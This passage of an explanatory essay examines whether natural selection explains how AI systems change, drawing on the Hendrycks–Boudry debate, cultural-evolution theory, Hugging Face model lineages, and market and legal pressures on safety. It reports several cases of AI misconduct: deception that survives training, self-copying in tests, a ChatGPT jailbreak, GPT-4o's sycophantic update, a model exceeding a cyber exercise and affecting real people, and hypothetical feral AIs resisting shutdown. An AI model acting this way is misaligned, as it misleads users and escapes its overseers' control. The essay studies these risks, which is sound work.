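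The two sides also disagree about whether current models deceive people. In their April paper, the three researchers pointed to deception that survives ordinary safety training. Boudry attributes it to how language models continue a story. They have learned from text written by people, who sometimes lie, so they produce lies where a lie would fit. He adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so the trait currently lowers fitness. The rejoinder argues that the origin of deception doesn't matter, because an AI that could deceive people would have leverage over them and might use it to gain the ability to copy itself with inherited changes.

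Boudry answers that real deception needs what he calls a "locus of interest". A moth whose wings resemble something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the pattern became common because it fooled predators. In Boudry's view, by contrast, the propagation of a deployed language model doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This is right about a single running copy but doubtful about a line of models. If customers keep an assistant that flatters them and the company trains the next version to resemble it, then misleading people has helped the trait spread, as it did for the moth. Boudry's answer also doesn't address the point about leverage. If a person gives an AI a password after reading a false message from it, the AI has the password whether or not it had any interest in getting it.

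In the April paper, the researchers also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have always controlled AI's reproduction. The rejoinder says that he misunderstood the comparison, which was about warnings that governments could have acted on. It also cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves. Boudry does not address these tests in his later essay.

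The remaining disagreement is about caution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that people often apply it without considering the benefits they give up. For example, when Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, they left people exposed to a disease that caused far more clots. But he is open to regulating AI, and he supports the researchers' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

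### Drexler's argument about what selection acts on

Boudry's later essay quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who had reached similar conclusions independently. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that people expect AI to behave like a creature because every intelligent thing they have known was one. An animal has to stay alive to reproduce, as all its ancestors did over billions of years. Its intelligence evolved because it helped with survival and reproduction, so a drive to survive underlies everything else the animal does.

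In machine learning, training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, to reduce its errors on a set of tasks, and researchers keep the architectures and training procedures that produce useful models. Neither process rewards a system for continuing to exist. Even a poor intermediate version contributes to later ones, unlike an animal that dies before breeding. The training algorithm calculates how to change each of that version's weights to reduce the error, then repeats the process with the result.

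Drexler adds that it is often unclear what the surviving individual would be. A single AI product may call on dozens of models, each running briefly to do one part of a job. Many copies of a system can also share what they learn, so the knowledge persists even though no individual does. He concludes that, by default, AI has no drive to survive and mostly responds to people's requests.

Companies withdraw AI models that sell badly and build on those that sell well, so selection does act on whole products, as Drexler partly acknowledges when he compares AI to domestic animals. The claim that no whole system has its survival at stake is therefore too strong. A weaker version of his point still holds, because a product survives by pleasing the people who choose it, and a model can do that without any drive to preserve itself.

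Drexler also describes how AI could come to behave like a creature. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive and gain power, and the models can imitate those people when the context prompts it. Boudry notes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed all of the wolf from the dog, which still sometimes bites. Language models have no wild ancestor to inherit such behaviour from, and Drexler expects their imitation of people to be easier to change than an animal's drives, because the imitation depends on context.

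He doesn't think any of this makes AI safe. Selection for pleasing people could produce systems that give us what we seem to want while weakening our judgement and independence, much as social media algorithms have already produced addiction and polarisation. Hendrycks has a similar worry about the "survival of the most addictive", but also predicts that AI will compete with us for its own sake.

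AI Prospects claims that the burden of proof favours Drexler's side. Those who think that capable AI is inherently dangerous have to show that every such system will be dangerous, whereas he has to show only that some designs stay under control. This argument works against people who think that intelligence always brings a desire for power, but not against Hendrycks. His claim is about which systems will become most influential, and a safe design could still lose its market to a less safe one.

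### If AI went feral

Hendrycks, Boudry, Friederich, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry all agree that very capable AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human control and blind selection acted on them for many generations. Boudry and Friederich expect that such AIs might seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds the ultimate soldier by enclosing millions of robots in a walled jungle. The robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to copy themselves.

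AIs that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve by blind selection. If they understood their situation, they might plan their own evolution and choose which features to keep. That would not necessarily help people, because the AIs would choose by their own criteria.

Feral AI would also descend from domesticated AI. A reader of Boudry's first essay on the exchange pointed out that feral dogs don't turn back into wolves and are still more likely to lick people than bite them. AI that people had bred to be docile might likewise stay fairly docile for a while after it escaped. How long it stayed docile would depend on how much docility slowed its spread.

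Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. Rob Brooks, writing in Open Forum, thinks escape will always be possible. Boudry doesn't expect feral AI to end humanity, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He admits that our ancestors drove several species of large animal to extinction, but says those animals had no intelligent defenders, while people facing feral AI would have domesticated AI on their side.

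Hendrycks's coalition of AIs, the "AI Leviathan", would have a similar role, and he describes it as AIs domesticating other AIs. But he warns that the coalition would be useless if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against people.

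## The view that natural selection is the wrong account of technology

Boudry, Friederich and Hendrycks disagree about who selects AI systems, but they all think selection helps explain what the systems are like. Some anthropologists, historians and economists doubt this. They accept that technology changes, and often that new things descend from old ones. But they think the changes come mainly from how people understand, design and impose things, and much less from some variants leaving more copies than others. One of these critics is Lewontin, whose three conditions both sides of the AI argument rely on.

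### Ideas that people rebuild

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people seldom copy ideas from one another. In an essay on memes published in 2000, he set three conditions for calling one thing a copy of another. The original must cause the copy, the two must be alike in the relevant respects, and the information that makes them alike must come from the original. Contagious laughter fails the last condition. One person's laugh sets off a similar laugh in another, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

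Learning a word involves both copying and rebuilding, according to *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014). A child can imitate the sound of "dog" but can't observe its meaning. If an adult looks at a terrier and says "what a nice dog", the child has to work out that the word also covers poodles but not cats. Similarly, a student who takes notes from a blackboard usually corrects the lecturer's spelling mistakes without thinking.

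When many people rebuild an idea in the same way, their versions converge on what Sperber and his colleagues call an *attractor*. English speakers each learned the word "red" from different things, but they agree on what a typical red looks like because their colour vision is much the same. An idea can therefore stay stable for centuries even if people transmit it inaccurately. This undermines a common argument for cultural selection, that people must be copying traditions faithfully because traditions are stable.

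Claidière and colleagues illustrate attraction with the word "data", which English took from Latin. Some people pronounce it "dar-ta" and others "day-ta", and "day-ta" fits better with the other sounds of English. Their invented figures show how many new utterances each existing one leads to:

| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

If "day-ta" starts as one utterance in 1,000, its share jumps to 44% after one step and eventually settles at 86%. Neither pronunciation is better at producing more of itself, since both figures on the diagonal are 5. If those were the only influences, "day-ta" would have stayed at one in 1,000. It spread because people who heard "dar-ta" often went on to say "day-ta".

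The Price equation can describe this case, but it assigns the entire rise of "day-ta" to the transmission term. Each "dar-ta" leads to nine new utterances in all and each "day-ta" to only 5.1, so the selection term favours "dar-ta", the pronunciation that loses. Claidière and colleagues regard selection as a special case of attraction, in which a type becomes common mainly by producing more of its own type. On this view, how much of a given change is due to selection has to be determined case by case.

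In 2002, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied to Sperber's earlier work, arguing that selection doesn't require exact copying and that strong attractors can even make selection easier to see. In an example adapted from theirs, beliefs about the moon range from "a lump of rock" to "a living being", but anyone who hears something in between remembers one extreme or the other, so soon only two beliefs are left. If believers in the living moon attract 10% more learners in each generation, their share will rise from half to 99% in fifty generations, just as if people had copied the belief exactly. Henrich and Boyd also pointed out that learners can reduce errors by averaging over several teachers.

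Claidière and Sperber answered in 2007 that attraction is probabilistic, so it keeps operating after the population has settled on a few beliefs. In the moon example, suppose that 5% of those who learn from believers in the living moon conclude that it is a rock, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Belief in the living moon then settles at 45% instead of taking over. If 10% make the mistake, that belief dies out despite its advantage. Henrich and Boyd are right that selection can work on ideas that people rebuild, but the result depends on which way people tend to rebuild them.

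AI involves both copying and rebuilding. A company that downloads a model gets an exact copy of its weights, but training may rebuild flattery each time. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that agree with them, a new model could learn to flatter even if none of its predecessors did. In that case, a company that discarded its models that flatter and started again from honest ones would soon have the same problem, unless it changed how people rate the answers.

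### Units, lineages and power

In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), Lewontin and the historian Joseph Fracchia criticise two kinds of theory. Older theories describe societies as passing through fixed stages, which requires an arbitrary standard of progress. Darwinian theories treat culture as a population of items that vary, pass between people and survive at different rates. Fracchia and Lewontin object that these theories have no clear account of what the items are or how people acquire them, and they doubt that replacing history with a metaphor of evolution is useful.

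Belief in one god shows why the units of selection are hard to identify. It comes with views about prayer, sin and authority, and someone who changes one of these may well revise the others, so it is not obvious whether to count one unit or many.

Lineages can be just as unclear. In another of Claidière and colleagues' examples, people have to hear a folktale five times on average before they remember it, so each person's version combines several tellings and has no single parent. Selection doesn't strictly need a single parent. If everyone who knows the tale tells it to six listeners, each telling produces on average a fifth of a new teller, and the number of tellers grows by 20% a round. But it would be difficult to say which earlier version any given version came from.

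Fracchia and Lewontin's objection about power is more serious. In the nineteenth century, some Welsh schools punished children for speaking Welsh. Someone counting speakers would see English spreading faster and might call it fitter, but the explanation would be who ran the schools and what they wanted.

The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* that explaining cultures or species by a general theory is compatible with explaining them by particular events. Biologists can accept, for example, that an asteroid helped kill off the dinosaurs without giving up natural selection.

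In *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), the economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen treat the habits of individuals and the routines of organisations, such as how a bank decides whom to lend to, as units of cultural evolution. They present Darwinism as a general framework that needs further explanations for each case, and power can be one of those explanations. The Welsh schools would then count as part of the environment in which English spread.

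This reply keeps the theory consistent but makes it less informative. If political history fully explains why English spread, calling English fitter only records how widely it spread. A similar record for AI traits can be useful, since it can show how many models developers would have to correct to eliminate a trait, but it can't be used to predict which traits will spread.

For AI, the problem of defining units is partly solved, because a file of weights has exact boundaries and anyone can check whether two files are identical. A trait such as deceptiveness is harder to define, as belief in one god is, because researchers have to decide which behaviour counts, and a model may deceive people in one setting and not in another.

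The psychologist Daniel Nettle takes a middle position. In *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), he argues that the real obstacle to a unified Darwinian theory of culture is that cultural cases differ so much from each other that some resemble genetic evolution more closely than others. AI alone covers much of that range. Downloading a model is closer to perfect copying than anything in biology, while an engineer who reads about a rival's design and builds something similar is rebuilding it, as the child does with the meaning of "dog".

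### Inventions as combinations of existing parts

The economist Brian Arthur raises a different objection in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), where he argues that gradual variation and selection cannot explain radical inventions. Engineers could not have arrived at the jet engine by making small changes to the piston engines of 1930s aircraft and keeping the best ones, because the jet engine works on a different principle. Its inventors combined compressors, turbines and combustion systems, all of which already existed in other machines.

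Arthur thinks that every technology is a combination of earlier ones, and that each can become a part of later ones. He calls this process *combinatorial evolution*. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, fits the description well. Its inventors combined several existing techniques in 2017, including attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of different words. They also dropped the step-by-step processing that earlier language models relied on.

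Arthur had tested the idea with the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak in a simulation published in 2006. The program started with one simple electronic component and a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. At each step it wired a few existing components together at random and tested the result. If the new circuit met a need better than any earlier one, the program kept it as a component for later circuits. Within about 250,000 steps, some runs had produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. There are about 10 to the power of 177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so a blind search would have been hopeless. The program succeeded because it built useful intermediate parts while meeting simpler needs.

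But the simulation also shows that combination and selection can work together. Combination supplied the new circuits, and the test determined which became parts of later ones. Arthur is really disputing the idea that variation has to consist of small changes to a single ancestor. Lewontin's conditions don't require that, and even in nature some variation comes from combination, as when bacteria pick up genes from other species.

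People design inventions on purpose, which is a harder problem for the Darwinian view. Claidière and colleagues give the example of fish hooks. Fishermen learn by trial and error, but they also imagine how a hook of a certain shape would work before making it, and they don't make the ones they expect to fail.

Hodgson and Knudsen reply that intentions have causes too, and that people with equally deliberate plans can compete and fail. Sony designed the Betamax video format and JVC designed VHS, both with great care. Design explains why both formats existed, but not why shops came to stock mostly VHS tapes.

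How much selection explains therefore depends on how well designers can predict the results. Suppose one possible design in ten works. Makers who choose at random will discard nine of every ten they build, and selection accounts for most of the fit between the product and its purpose. Engineers whose designs work nine times out of ten will discard only one in ten, so most of the fit comes from their knowledge. For AI, the role of selection probably varies by trait. Developers can predict fairly accurately that a larger model trained on more data will make fewer errors, but they have often been surprised by how their models behave.

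### The responsibility of engineers

In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson responds to talk of "human-AI co-evolution" by rejecting, on moral grounds, biological metaphors for systems that people engineer. She argues that engineers' power over what they make gives them a kind of responsibility that nobody has towards true evolution. Even if the use of AI changed human genes by changing which people had children, in her view our awareness of what we were doing would make this more like engineering than evolution.

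Evolutionary language can provide an excuse. A company whose chatbot encouraged users to talk to it for hours might say that the market had selected the habit, even though the company decided which chatbot to release and whether to correct the habit in the next version. In the earlier example of engagement-seeking assistants, developers chose the correction rate.

Bryson's argument concerns how people should talk about AI, and does not show that selection is absent. Dog breeders are responsible for aggressive breeds even though the breeds evolved. A company that knew competition favoured a harmful trait would be more to blame for ignoring it, because it could have foreseen the result. The evolutionary account can also help identify who is responsible when no single engineer is. If every company would lose customers by acting alone, governments that could set a common rule bear some of the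 blame for not doing so.

Hendrycks makes the most Darwinian argument about AI, but he also asks companies and governments to change the conditions of competition. Bryson's warning applies better to Kevin Kelly and others who describe technology as having tendencies of its own.

### Family trees of cornets and programming languages

If technology changes by descent, researchers should be able to reconstruct its family trees. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge tried this with cornets, small relatives of the trumpet that he had collected for decades. As he and Belinda Barnet discuss in their interview *Material Cultural Evolution*, he had studied fossils for nearly forty years, mainly those of trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals. He and Stephen Jay Gould had proposed that species mostly stay the same for long periods and change in short bursts, a pattern they called *punctuated equilibrium*.

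The blog post *Cornets* (2013) traces how Eldredge's diagram changed. He first drew a tree of 36 cornets, based on 17 features of their form. It looked more like a bush, with the same features appearing in many branches at almost the same time. In 2007 he and the biologist Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. They analysed the same data in three ways, producing a tree that joined the most similar instruments, a tree that needed the fewest changes of features, and a network with cross-links between branches. They then added to the first tree only the cross-links that at least one feature supported in the second kind of analysis.

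The cornet's history explains why they needed cross-links. In about 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player's left hand a better grip. Within a few years other makers were putting left-hand bells on cheap cornets that still had an older type of valve. An old design had acquired a feature from a newer one, rather as if crocodiles had acquired feathers from birds.

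*Cornets* doubts that anyone else could repeat Tëmkin and Eldredge's method of combining the three analyses, so the details of their network are uncertain, but the borrowing itself is clear from the instruments. Their 2007 paper presented the history of the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument, as a tree, but later researchers redrew that history as a network too.

Family trees can be useful even when borrowing occurs. *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?* reports simulations of languages that borrowed from each other. At realistic levels of borrowing, standard methods still recovered the shape of the tree, though they tended to underestimate the age of its branches. Gray, Greenhill and Ross add that descent with modification doesn't depend on memes, so Sperber's objection that culture isn't copied exactly doesn't undermine this kind of research.

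Borrowing changes which traits can spread. A gene that makes an animal less likely to reproduce usually disappears along with the animal's descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that when people also learn from non-relatives, a trait can spread even if it lowers the fitness of those who have it. Similarly, a feature could spread between AI companies even if it loses money for each of them.

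Sergi Valverde and Ricard Solé studied programming languages, where influences are easier to document because designers often name the languages they borrowed from. C++, for instance, combines C with ideas from an older language, Simula. *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages* summarises how they used network theory to reconstruct lines of descent from these influences. The method recovered the main recognised classes of language and showed a great deal of horizontal exchange. New languages appeared in bursts, when designers combined parts of earlier ones, often to suit new kinds of computer or new groups of users.

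*Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, a study of weaving and languages among speakers of the Kra-Dai languages of Asia, found that looms had changed in bursts while basic vocabulary changed gradually, probably through the build-up of random changes. Arthur's account would predict the bursts, but they don't count against selection, because the bodies of animals and plants also evolve in bursts, as the paper notes. A burst could come from human design or from natural selection in a new environment.

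### Family trees of AI models

The AI models on Hugging Face provide a better test of descent than cornets do, because developers often record which model they started from and researchers don't have to infer it from similarities. To test whether related models were alike, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, a short text listing its language, licence, task and so on, as a rough equivalent of DNA. They counted the terms in each text, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and scored each pair of models from 0 to 1 by how closely their terms matched.

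They calculated these scores for parents and children, siblings, cousins and more distant relatives, and compared them with the scores of random pairs. Because 500 children of one model form 124,750 sibling pairs, they scored only a sample of pairs. They also tried two other similarity measures and repeated all three on model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models. In every version, related models resembled each other less the more generations separated them.

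The best evidence that the changes were directed is that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parents. Suppose a parent has ten traits, and three of them change in each of its two children. If the changes are random, the children will usually differ from each other in more traits than either differs from the parent. If the same three changes occur in both, the children will be identical to each other but still differ from the parent in three traits.

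Laufer and colleagues then looked at particular traits:

| Trait | Direction of change | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From restrictive and company licences towards ones with fewer conditions | 15% of children had a different licence from their parent |
| Task | From basic processing, through translation and text generation, towards classification and reinforcement learning | 23% had a different task |
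| Language | From many languages towards a few, and above all English | Children listed far fewer languages than their parents |
| Documentation | From long descriptions towards short, automatic ones | A child's card was about half as long as its parent's |

Surprisingly, many developers appeared to drop licence conditions that the original company required them to keep. For example, models under Google's Gemma licence, which restricts some uses, often had derivatives under licences with no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

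To test whether these changes had a consistent direction, the researchers took the twenty most common licences and checked which licence in each pair more often replaced the other. They then searched for the ordering that agreed with as many of these results as possible, and the best one agreed with 132 out of 140 (94%). They say an ordering would fit only about half the results if the changes were random. A search for the best ordering would probably do somewhat better than that by chance, but still fall well short of 94%.

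Licence changes can run in a consistent direction without models passing through a series of stages. Suppose that 500 models with a company licence and 500 with an open one each have one child. In a fifth of cases, the child's developer ignores the parent's licence and chooses by habit, picking the open licence nine times out of ten. Ninety children then switch from the company licence to the open one, and only ten switch the other way. The same habit applied to twenty licences would produce a perfectly consistent ordering. This is attraction in Sperber's sense, since these developers tend to choose the same licence whatever the parent's licence was.

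Some of the attraction may come from software rather than opinion. About 30% of the models derived from other models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and fine-tuning tools probably generated these cards. Hugging Face has also changed the information it asks developers for, so some apparent changes in the models may only reflect changes in its forms.

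### Descent without selection

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drifts reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. Such pressures could act through selection, but comparing parents with their children measures only the transmission term of the Price equation. The selection term depends on which parents have more children. In the licence example, every model had exactly one child, so the open licence's share rose from 50% to 58% without any contribution from selection.

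A family tree can show that one thing descends from another, and roughly when a feature appeared or vanished, but not why. The most popular Victorian cornet, which many makers copied from Courtois, almost disappeared around 1900, apparently because fashion changed rather than because of any fault in its sound. The tree would have looked the same if a better instrument had replaced it.

Programming languages might have gained and lost users in the same way even if programmers had no preferences among them. *A cultural diffusion model for the rise and fall of programming languages* (Valverde and Solé, 2015) reproduces the statistical patterns of these gains and losses with a simple model. Programmers in the model can use several languages, and they adopt or reject languages that other programmers use. None of these rules depends on how good a language is.

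Copying alone can produce a clear winner. If 100 programmers use ten equally good languages, ten to each, and every year each programmer switches to the language of a randomly chosen colleague, they will eventually all use the same language. Each of the ten languages has a one-in-ten chance of being the survivor. A historian who saw only the result might conclude that the winner had been the fittest.

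To detect selection, researchers would have to compare variants that differ in only one trait and see which ones people copy more. Public records of AI models make part of this possible, because they show how many other models developers have built from each one. For a trait such as flattery, researchers would also have to test each model for it, and then check whether developers built more often on models that flatter users than on equally capable models that point out users' mistakes.

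## Whether buyers and regulators favour safe AI

Customers largely determine, through what they reward, whether developers build more often on models that flatter. Hendrycks and his critics agree that customers, companies and governments currently decide which AI systems spread, but disagree about whether those choices favour safety. Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe, while Boudry and Friederich point to industries that became safer while companies competed.

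### What AI gave up for performance

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million moves a second. Engineers had written its rules, so they could inspect them and explain its choices. Twenty years later, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Hendrycks reports that it was beating typical human players within two hours and could soon have beaten Deep Blue easily. It could also learn other games, such as Go. But nobody could explain its moves by reading the millions of learned numbers that produced them.

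Hendrycks sees this as part of a long trend. Developers first wrote rules for their programs, then chose which features of the data the programs should use, then let the programs find the features themselves, and finally let them learn without human supervision. At each step people understood and controlled the programs less. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb and hotwire a car, although its makers had tried to make it refuse. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some economic reasons to make models safer, but thinks that demand for performance outweighs them.

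This history shows that people will give up transparency for a large gain in performance, but it is weaker evidence that they don't care about safety. Deep Blue was safe mainly because it could only play chess. Opacity spread because it came with better performance. Customers never had a choice between a transparent language model and an equally good opaque one, since nobody knew how to build the transparent one.

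How companies act when safety would slow them down is better evidence. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition makes every leading AI company spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Nathan Calvin, another critic, published a list of Anthropic's failings, which is reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The list includes Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

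Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered by listing what the company had done for safety: it had supported a California AI law when regulation was unpopular, added strong safeguards against biological weapons to its models, and delayed a model called Mythos. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the industry.

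Amodei also wrote that these steps were very costly commercially. This is evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, but it also suggests that the company did not recover the cost from customers. A costly practice can still spread if something other than sales rewards it, such as a law that makes competitors adopt it too.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight worldwide. By 2018–2022, according to the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, the rate was one in 13.7 million, so flying had become about forty times safer. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, so American airlines were competing harder during the decades of improvement.

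Boudry and Friederich attribute improvements in aviation safety to better engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers' demand for safe flights. Airlines investigate accidents thoroughly because a bad record loses them customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

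Competition has sometimes made products less safe. Boeing rushed to develop its 737 MAX to match a new Airbus, and left a new automatic control system out of the pilots' manuals. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft for twenty months in the United States, and the affair cost Boeing billions of dollars. Even in one of the safest industries, a company under competitive pressure compromised safety in a way its customers couldn't see, and fixed the problem only after the crashes.

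Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear power. Engineers' estimates of how often a reactor core will suffer damage fell over the decades, although early critics had predicted that companies would compete to build cheap reactors at the expense of safety. Boudry and Friederich cite a 2007 comparison in which Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that nuclear power in Europe caused about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, and coal about 25.

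Customers did little to make nuclear power safer, since electricity from a safe reactor is the same as electricity from a dangerous one. Governments imposed the standards, and some analysts think they went too far. Coal gives more reason to doubt that buyers and regulators will favour safety. It kills about 350 times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, yet countries went on burning it for decades. Most of its victims die of illnesses that air pollution makes more likely, and doctors can seldom attribute a particular death to a particular power station. By contrast, the reactor that caused the Chernobyl disaster was easy to identify. Regulators were much stricter about nuclear power, whose deaths were easier to see, than about coal, which killed more people.

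Boudry and Friederich also give two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. The first is its range of uses. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, and engineers can work through them one by one. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power in a few hands, or seize computing power for itself, and there are probably other dangers nobody has listed. The second is that engineers mostly don't understand how a language model works, whereas they do understand how a reactor works.

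They reply that a system with many uses will face many tests, so people will select it by many criteria, and that this does not favour selfishness. This may be true, but a system that isn't selfish could still be unsafe. Testers select only against the faults they look for. If a hundred teams each test an assistant for a different kind of harm and none tests for flattery, an assistant that flatters its users can still pass every test.

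### The flattering update of GPT-4o

Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On Thursday the 24th, the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and by Friday all users had it. The new version praised people excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

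OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why an update made a model more flattering. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

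Suppose the main training signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, honesty scores 0.9 and flattery 0.66. If they count for 60%, honesty scores 0.70 and flattery 0.78, so training will produce a model that flatters. Users' ratings are the same in both cases, but developers decide how much they count.

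Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. The company launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its statement of 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings look good.

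Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that training on people's approval would produce "yes men", and the launch supports his prediction. The withdrawal supports Boudry and Friederich, who expect companies to correct bad behaviour quickly. But this flattery was strong enough to be obvious within days. A model that flattered people a little more than its predecessor would have pleased the same test users, and OpenAI would probably have kept it.

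GPT-4o's later history shows how attached users can become. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The campaigners kept the model available for about six more months, which helped it survive but not spread. But OpenAI also responded to the complaints in August by making GPT-5 warmer. The company reported no increase in flattery in its tests, so it may have passed on the warmth that people missed without the flattery that had done harm. If so, buyers affected what the next model inherited, and the company's tests limited that influence.

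### Faults that buyers cannot see

Users can in principle notice flattery, but it is much harder to notice that a model would deceive its developers if it had the chance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to do catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company now rates the risk of such harm "low", up from "very low".

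METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI companies' systems, examined the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

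If current models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, their record doesn't show that people have successfully bred them to be docile, as they have domestic animals. Similarly, a farmer who can hold a calf still with one hand knows that it is weak, but knows very little about how it will behave as a bull. The models' weakness may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research, although catastrophic risks from this were still low.

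There is also direct evidence that the models are not fully docile. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so ordinary customers would have been unlikely to see this behaviour.

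If METR can't confidently rule out misalignment with access to Anthropic's internal report, someone choosing an assistant for a small business can't either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies publish results from alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests.

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose customers would pay $30 a month for an assistant they knew to be safe and $20 for one they knew to be unsafe. A safe one costs $26 to supply and an unsafe one $18. If customers could tell them apart, both would sell at a profit. If they can't, and half the assistants are safe, they will pay $25 at most. The makers of safe assistants then lose a dollar on every customer and leave the market,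 even though every customer prefers a safe assistant and would pay more than it costs to supply. An inspector whom customers trusted could keep safe assistants on the market by identifying them, which is a good reason to want reviewers with more access than METR had in October.

### Lawsuits

Courts can make companies pay for harm that customers did not foresee. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has protections for children and will keep improving them, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on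 ChatGPT on average.

The suits also target the trait that OpenAI's test users liked. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the states' claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. OpenAI describes the GPT-4o episode as a mistake, and no court has yet ruled on the states' claim. But if the states win, a trait that raises usage will also cost companies money, which will give them a reason to remove it even from models that customers like.

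In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and make Facebook and Instagram safer for children. The safety measures bound only Meta, and Levy reports that it quickly urged competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI's spokesperson likewise asked for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". A company that has to be careful has an interest in making its rivals careful too, so a lawsuit against one company can lead to rules for all of them.

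Liability works best for harm that leaves evidence. A chatbot's conversations are written down, so a family can show a court what it told their son. No transcript could prove that years of flattery had made a population worse at judging its own ideas.

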